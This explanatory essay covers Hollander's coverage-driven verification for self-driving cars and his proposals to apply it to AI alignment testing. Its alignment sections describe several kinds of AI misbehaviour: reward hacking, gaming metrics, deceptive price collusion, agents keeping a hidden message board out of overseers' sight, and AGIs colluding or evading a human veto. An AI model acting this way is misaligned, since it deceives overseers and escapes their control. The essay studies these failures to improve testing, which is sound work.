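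Much of Hollander's 2019 argument is now in the standard. The introduction to ASAM (2026) describes tools that generate many variants of a scenario, collect the results and use them to measure safety. Testers can also change a scenario without editing the original, which is close to the "soft" scenarios his Haifa audience wanted in 2015. But the language has no built-in way to state how common each value of a parameter is, so users have to supply that with outside code. They need this information to estimate residual risk, though they can look for bugs without it.

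Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, tests them with Foretify, OpenSCENARIO 2.0 and a ready-made Foretellix package of motorway scenarios. Adoption has been slower outside such commercial tools. Gamage and Gamage (2026), in *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, found that many tools support the XML format and few support the DSL, though a scenario that needs 150 to 300 lines of XML takes only 20 to 50 in the DSL. They wrote a compiler to run DSL scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In their demonstration, a lorry overtakes the test car, cuts in and brakes hard. A non-programmer could probably guess that the line `position(distance: lag, behind: hero, at: start)` places the lorry a set distance behind the car.

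### Two forecasts

Hollander ended the interview by predicting that companies would devote more people and money to edge cases. They seem to have done so, though much of the evidence comes from his own company, Foretellix. Binyamini told the newsletter #movingpeople that edge cases are the last ten percent of the work but take ninety percent of the effort. Zhao and colleagues, who don't work for Foretellix, say that testing commonly concentrates on high-risk scenarios. But in 2020 Binyamini told Sinai that manufacturers were cutting budgets for fully automated driving and that some were moving resources to driver assistance.

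He was less sure that companies would pool their scenario libraries, saying only that it "might happen". Public authorities have taken up part of the idea. DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, set out what common lists of scenarios can contribute to proving safety in *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024). Another French document, *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, treats selecting scenarios as a main challenge, because a regulator can stage or write into a rule only a limited number of them. These efforts fall short of manufacturers donating their own libraries, and Torc got its package from a supplier.

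### Crash rates over real miles

The main rival view is that the best evidence of safety is how often driverless cars crash on real roads compared with human drivers. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call this comparison easy to grasp and a key benchmark so far. Foretellix's 2019 slogan was about moving from "quantity of miles" to "quality of coverage".

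Hollander has used deaths per mile himself. After an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, he compared Uber's one death in about 2 million miles with the rate for human drivers in the United States, about one per 100 million miles (Foretellix, 2018). As in 2015, he expected fatal accidents to continue even with much safer cars, and he wanted the public to be able to look up, for each accident, how well the manufacturer had tested for it.

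The traditional objection to measuring safety by miles driven is that proving safety takes too many miles. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving about 300 million miles without a death, so a manufacturer would need roughly that many death-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate. RAND researchers concluded from similar calculations that testers "cannot drive their way to safety". Jones, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, objected that the researchers had not tied their numbers to human accidents. That objection doesn't apply to the 300 million figure, which is calculated from the human death rate.

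It applies only to deaths, though, and injuries are far more common. In the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared the crash rate of the company's cars over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with the rate for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has as much of a stake in measuring safety by miles as Foretellix has in measuring it by scenarios, but the study gives direct evidence about harm, which no coverage report does. No company had a driverless record this large in 2019.

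Real roads also contain things that nobody put on a list. A Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco after wrongly predicting that the bus's front section would keep moving. Foretellix's *The Cruise Recall* presents this as a reason to buy more thorough testing. It is at least as good a reason to watch real traffic, because that is how the fault was found.

Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to establish whether its vehicles cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a better than even chance of driving that far without a death. Kusano and colleagues break their results down by type of crash, which partly provides the figures Hollander asked for, but dividing them further by rain, city and junction would soon leave too few crashes in each group to compare. Outsiders also depend on what companies disclose.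 In testimony to Congress, the safety engineer Koopman (2023) said the law should require openness about crashes.

A safety record based on miles driven also depends on the software and streets involved. When a manufacturer rewrites its driving software or enters a snowy city for the first time, the old record may be a poor guide. Before it has any new miles to count, the manufacturer has to decide whether to put the car on the road, and it needs tests to make that decision.

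## Does he think the method can make AI systems safer?

Hollander thinks the method can help. In 2015 he expected to contribute almost nothing directly to the safety of advanced AI, but by 2026 he was writing a series of posts about applying CDV to it. He has made most of this argument only in writing. His spoken remarks are in a 90-minute recording of his session for people connected with Safeguarded AI, and his slides from October 2025 give a shorter version of that talk.

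His subject is alignment, meaning whether an AI system reliably does what the people it acts for intend, in the situations where they use it. In July 2015, when many people called this goal "friendly AI", Hollander told verification engineers in Foretellix's *Verifying friendly AI* that it was their "final, most important" project. His example was another spec bug, with much worse consequences. A very capable AI asked to eliminate cancer could do so by killing everybody, and if its designers ruled that out, it could put everybody in suspended animation.

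He also thought such an AI would design its own successor, which would design another, so engineers would have to show that a property held in every later version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "friendly AI", had proposed formal verification and implied that this is how engineers verify complex chips. Hollander called the claim about chips "obviously wrong", since engineers find most hardware bugs with CDV. But he assumed that Yudkowsky was right about friendly AI and that its verification would have to be mainly mathematical.

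Hollander wrote in a post that he lacked the mathematics to work on making AI systems safer and didn't plan to do much about it, but he expected his work on robots and cars to help indirectly. For instance, the makers of a domestic robot must decide what it should do when it must choose between two bad outcomes, and they first need a way to think of such conflicts. In a note added to the post in July 2026, he said that after a decade of verifying autonomous systems he was now trying to contribute directly.

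### A machine for the task

He made his first detailed proposal in writing in June 2025, in Foretellix's *The V&V method* (2025), where V&V stands for verification and validation. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level or beyond. He suggested that for most complex tasks, people should tell an AGI to build and verify a machine for the task, such as an automated vehicle or a system for curing cancer, rather than tell it to do the task directly.

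The machine has a limited job and cannot radically improve itself. If its owners want a better machine, the AGI has to design and verify a new one. AGIs and people test the machine in simulation, using scenarios and a coverage map, and write a safety case that other AGIs and people criticise. People then decide whether to deploy it.

This partly avoids the problem that had made Hollander favour proof in 2015, because testers examine one fixed machine at a time and no longer have to vouch for an endless line of successors. However, the AGI that builds the machine must follow the procedure and accept a human veto, and he says that ensuring this is an unsolved problem outside his proposal. In 2015 he had dismissed an "off" switch because the AI would be too smart for it, and such an AI could presumably get round a veto too. He also admits that collusion between the AGIs that design, test and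 criticise the machine could be fatal to the scheme.

A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes an objection to limited "tool" AI that also bears on this plan. Once a tool is released, a user can repeatedly ask it which action would be best and feed the answer to a robot, which turns the tool into an agent. This is a serious problem for a machine that gives advice on anything, but much less so for one that only drives a car, so the plan is strongest where the task is narrow.

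Readers asked Hollander how he could call the method practical when he had no solution for scheming, where an AI deliberately deceives the people overseeing it. He replied in a LessWrong comment that scheming could in theory break any form of oversight, but that his method would still remove many milder failures and leave records that people could audit easily. This is a fair defence of the method as one layer among several, which is how he presents it. Hollander (2025) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was "not a silver bullet" but could buy time.

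### What he presented in October 2025

In the October 2025 slides, Hollander asked whether "autonomy-grade V&V" can make AI safer. He said he had started worrying about AI safety about ten years earlier but had not expected the problem to arrive so soon.

His main claim about AI was that a system that can repeatedly find bugs, including spec bugs, can mostly fix the more innocent kind of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning the training reward without doing what the designers wanted. His examples were a program that went round in circles in a boat-racing game instead of racing, a robot that blocked the camera's view so that it appeared to have grasped an object, and a chatbot that stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users tended to give more negative ratings.

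The chatbot shows why a coverage map is useful. If few of its users speak Croatian, its average score will hardly change when it stops answering them properly. A map with language as a dimension would have a Croatian bucket, and nearly every test in that bucket would fail.

He also argued that training an AI is becoming more like testing it. When engineers find that a car handles cut-ins badly, they collect more examples, by day and night and on curves and straight roads, and train on those. They need the same variety of examples to find the fault, fix it and check the fix. Hollander had this loop in mind when he turned to language models the following year.

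### A coverage map for an AI chief executive

According to the 2026 LessWrong post signed Yoav, Anthropic found that training its Claude models on examples of good behaviour barely improved their alignment. Training them on documents about Claude's principles, and on fictional stories of AI characters reasoning under pressure, cut misaligned behaviour by a factor of three or more. Hollander proposed using an explicit coverage map to choose those stories and the tests that follow.

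His test case is an "AI CEO", a future system that runs a company. Its developers would train it by reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the reward may come months after a decision. Hollander took the example from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had argued that such training tends to produce misaligned agents. A good chief executive sometimes withholds information and manages what others believe, and these skills are close to dishonesty.

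The map might include the type of temptation, the AI's role, the severity of the situation and the principle at stake. Hollander crossed two of these and randomised the rest, with made-up results for three buckets:

| Role of the AI | What tempts it | Share of planned tests run | Share of tests failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI CEO | Profit | 23% | 0.5% |
| AI assistant | Self-preservation | 100% | 1.1% |
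| AI researcher | Reputation | 95% | 5.2% |

The AI researcher has the most obvious problem. The AI CEO seems to do best, but its result is the least reliable. If the plan was 1,000 tests per bucket, the AI CEO has had only 230, with about one failure. Even if its true failure rate were the same as the AI assistant's, there would be more than a one-in-four chance of seeing at most one failure in 230 tests. A manager who saw only the last column might deploy the AI CEO, even though the company knew least about its safety.

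Developers would first write a few stories for each bucket and train the model on them. They would then test the model, sort its failures by bucket and train it more on the weak areas. After the long reinforcement learning stage, they would test every bucket again, because that stage might have undone some of the earlier training. If it had, they would try to repair the model. A more expensive option would be to return to the version from before reinforcement learning, fix it and repeat the reinforcement learning. Finally, they would decide whether the model was safe enough to deploy.

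If a simulated AI CEO quietly agreed on prices with a competitor in one or two runs, Hollander would vary the details of those runs to see how far the problem extends, then train on the whole area instead of the particular cases. If the map already had a bucket for price collusion, the developers had trained too little on it. If nobody had thought of collusion, the failure is a spec bug and the map needs new buckets. He notes that competing models have already formed price cartels in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated year of running a business.

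The number of simulations needed depends heavily on how many dimensions the map has. Six dimensions of five values each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 buckets, for a total of 375. Every test falls into 15 buckets, one for each pair, so 1,000 tests per bucket would take at least 25,000 simulations. Running that many short conversations is easy enough, but each of these simulations has to represent months of business, with competitors, regulators and a board.

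The AI CEO might run a restaurant, a vending-machine company or something nobody has tried before, and each business could need its own dimensions in the map. Hollander calls this "perhaps the hardest problem". He suggests going through businesses one kind at a time, sampling them at random, or organising the map by type of harm instead, but doesn't claim that any of these is enough.

A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. A car crash is easy to recognise, but checking the AI CEO might require judging whether it withheld "too much" from its board. Hollander admits that varied tests push a model towards passing the checks everywhere, which is the same as behaving well only if the checks are right. More coverage cannot fix a bad check, and this problem may limit the method more than the number of buckets does.

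The best evidence for his general point comes from Anthropic. Its researchers largely blamed gaps in safety training for earlier Claude models' misbehavior in tests where they acted as agents. Most of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools. In Hollander's terms, the training missed a whole value of one dimension. This shows that gaps in coverage can matter a great deal, but the researchers found this one without using his map.

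Nobody has yet shown that a formal map would work better than the variety Anthropic already builds into its stories. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Yoav called the proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result" and said its alignment side was reasoning by analogy.

### Misalignment as a bug

On 9 July 2026, in the first post of his new series for Foretellix, Hollander argued that many alignment failures in deployed systems resemble ordinary bugs. Either the system did what its makers asked but they had asked for the wrong thing, or its training examples didn't distinguish what they meant from something that usually occurred alongside it. He illustrated this with an imagined medical AI that diagnoses patients, manages their treatment and calls a doctor when necessary.

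In the simplest case, the AI marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this raises its reward. Nobody told it not to, and it doesn't hide what it does. Hollander calls this both a misalignment and a simple spec bug, which the developers can fix by adding a requirement once they notice it. They can't detect the bug from the reward, which goes up, so they would need a separate check, such as whether patients with "resolved" symptoms soon come back with the same complaint.

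His next case is harder to see. The AI is careful when a doctor is present and cuts corners when none is. In its training examples, the cases with a doctor present were also the more severe ones. The developers wanted it to learn "be careful when the case is severe", but "be careful when a doctor is present" fitted the examples about as well. The two rules can be compared across all four combinations:

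| Case | Doctor | Intended behaviour | Learned behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | Present | Careful | Careful |
| Mild | Absent | Routine | Routine |
| Mild | Present | Routine | Careful |
| Severe | Absent | Careful | Routine |

The error in the third row wastes some time, and the one in the fourth could kill a patient. An overall score may hide the fatal error. If 20 of 10,000 test cases are severe with no doctor present, an AI that mishandles all 20 can still get 99.8% of the cases right. Grouping cases by both severity and whether a doctor is present puts those 20 in their own bucket, where the failure rate is 100%. Training on more cases like these then teaches the AI to tell the two rules apart.

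This is the most convincing example in Hollander's writing on alignment, because the reward was correct and the fault still shows up in an ordinary coverage table. But as with any coverage map, someone has to think to list the doctor's presence as a dimension.

Hollander compared his categories with Anthropic's published safety report on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and found no clear example of either simple case. The more prominent failures in the report, which fit his description less neatly, involved a model that knew an action was unwanted and took it anyway. In one business simulation, the model refused in writing to join a price-fixing scheme while privately planning to match the cartel's prices. Hollander suggested that AI companies may already remove the simple failures before they publish. If so, the leading companies need his help least with the failures that are his clearest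 examples, though hospitals and firms that adapt their models may still need it.

A coverage map also helps more when failures are uncommon. A tester would notice almost at once if an AI agent cheated in 60% of test runs. But if it cheated in 1%, ten runs would usually show no cheating, and knowing which conditions make cheating likely would be much more useful.

Hollander was due to speak in the SOTIF session in Changchun two days after he published the July post. The short biography in the FISITA programme describes his focus as automated vehicles. Zhang, a SOTIF specialist who had written about extending Hollander's alignment proposal to robots, was looking forward to the talk. Neither source shows what Hollander said there or whether he discussed alignment.

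### Does good character make coverage unnecessary?

A LessWrong reader named David objected that coverage is mostly unnecessary if developers align an AI by giving it a good character, as Anthropic tries to do. He wrote that nobody expects chief executives to become more ethical with experience, so putting a model through more situations shouldn't make it more ethical either. He conceded that coverage could matter for developers who don't rely on character, or for guarding against damage from later reinforcement learning.

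Yoav replied that the aim was to find out where the character training had worked and where it "silently didn't". An instruction to have good character leaves nearly everything unstated, including what to do about price collusion, so developers who rely on it have more situations to explore.

The reply is persuasive about testing. A person can be honest with friends and dishonest about taxes, so a developer who wants to know whether a model's good character holds up without supervision has to test it in that situation. The reply is less persuasive about training, which was half of his proposal. If teaching principles works better than giving examples of good behaviour, a model may handle many situations that none of its stories described. Developers may then not need a story for every bucket, though it would take experiments to find out how many they do need.

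### Safety or security?

Hollander also asked whether alignment is more like safety or security. Safety testing checks that a car doesn't hit things by accident, while security testing checks that nobody can break into its software. A fault that appears in one situation in a million may be an acceptable accident risk, but an attacker who knows about it can cause that situation every time. Hollander accepts that failure rates likewise mean little for an AI that adapts to being tested.

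He puts most of his proposal on the safety side, because it starts with an already mostly aligned model and searches for the corner cases where training has failed. That is reasonable if the model is mostly aligned, but part of the testers' job is to find out whether it is. In the July post he conceded that strategic deception, the case his method handles worst, "may hold most of the risk weight". Removing the ordinary failures would still make strange behaviour easier to interpret, since there would be fewer innocent explanations for it.

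He restated the distinction that August in response to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In Foretellix's *V and V takes on pacing the frontier*, Hollander discussed what developers should do with the extra time that pacing would give them. His example was a recent incident at OpenAI, whose AI agents had run a hidden message board inside an internal software repository since early May. The company wiped the board in July without knowing it was there, and the agents rebuilt it within days.

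He proposed that developers go back to the last saved version of a model that passed their tests, change the training, test the result under heavy pressure and repeat until it passes. He acknowledged that AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. He thought the new part was doing this against an explicit map, so that developers respond to a failure by adding new dimensions and checks, and keep a record of what they have never checked.

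That record is a useful addition, because a company deciding whether to proceed can otherwise mistake a lack of tests for a lack of problems. Choosing which version to go back to is harder. If nobody noticed the message board for two months, tests in that time might have marked a faulty version as good. Hollander proposes testing thoroughly all along, but this helps only with faults that the tests can detect.

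### Who would pay for it?

Even if the method works, somebody must have a reason to pay for it. Car makers do, because investigators examine accidents, and a bad enough accident can bankrupt the company and send somebody to jail. Chip companies can also lose a fortune on a design with too many bugs. Hollander wrote in his LessWrong comments that such companies often have a verification team larger than the design team, with incentives to find as many important bugs as possible, and that senior managers review the evidence before release.

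He thought the equivalent pressure "barely exists" for AI. When a system acts unpredictably, it can be hard to hold anybody legally responsible, and companies then choose to "ship faster" over doing expensive testing. He suggested linking each AI agent's actions to an identifiable person or company, and cited a framework in Singapore that makes organisations accountable for their agents. A company responsible for an AI CEO could then use its coverage map to show a court that it had taken reasonable care, and an insurer could use the same map to set its premium.

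Hollander says incentives are outside his expertise. One weakness of the proposal is that it mostly affects the companies that deploy an AI for a particular job, not the laboratories that train the underlying models. A hospital can test its medical AI and restrict what it does, but may have to rely on its supplier to correct a fault in the original training.

The map could also be used against the company that made it. If an AI CEO fixed prices and company records showed 23% coverage for decisions under profit temptation, a claimant's lawyer would ask why the company had deployed the system. A company that expects that question may test more, or may decide not to keep a map. Liability would encourage careful testing only if courts and regulators treated a missing map at least as harshly as an incomplete one.
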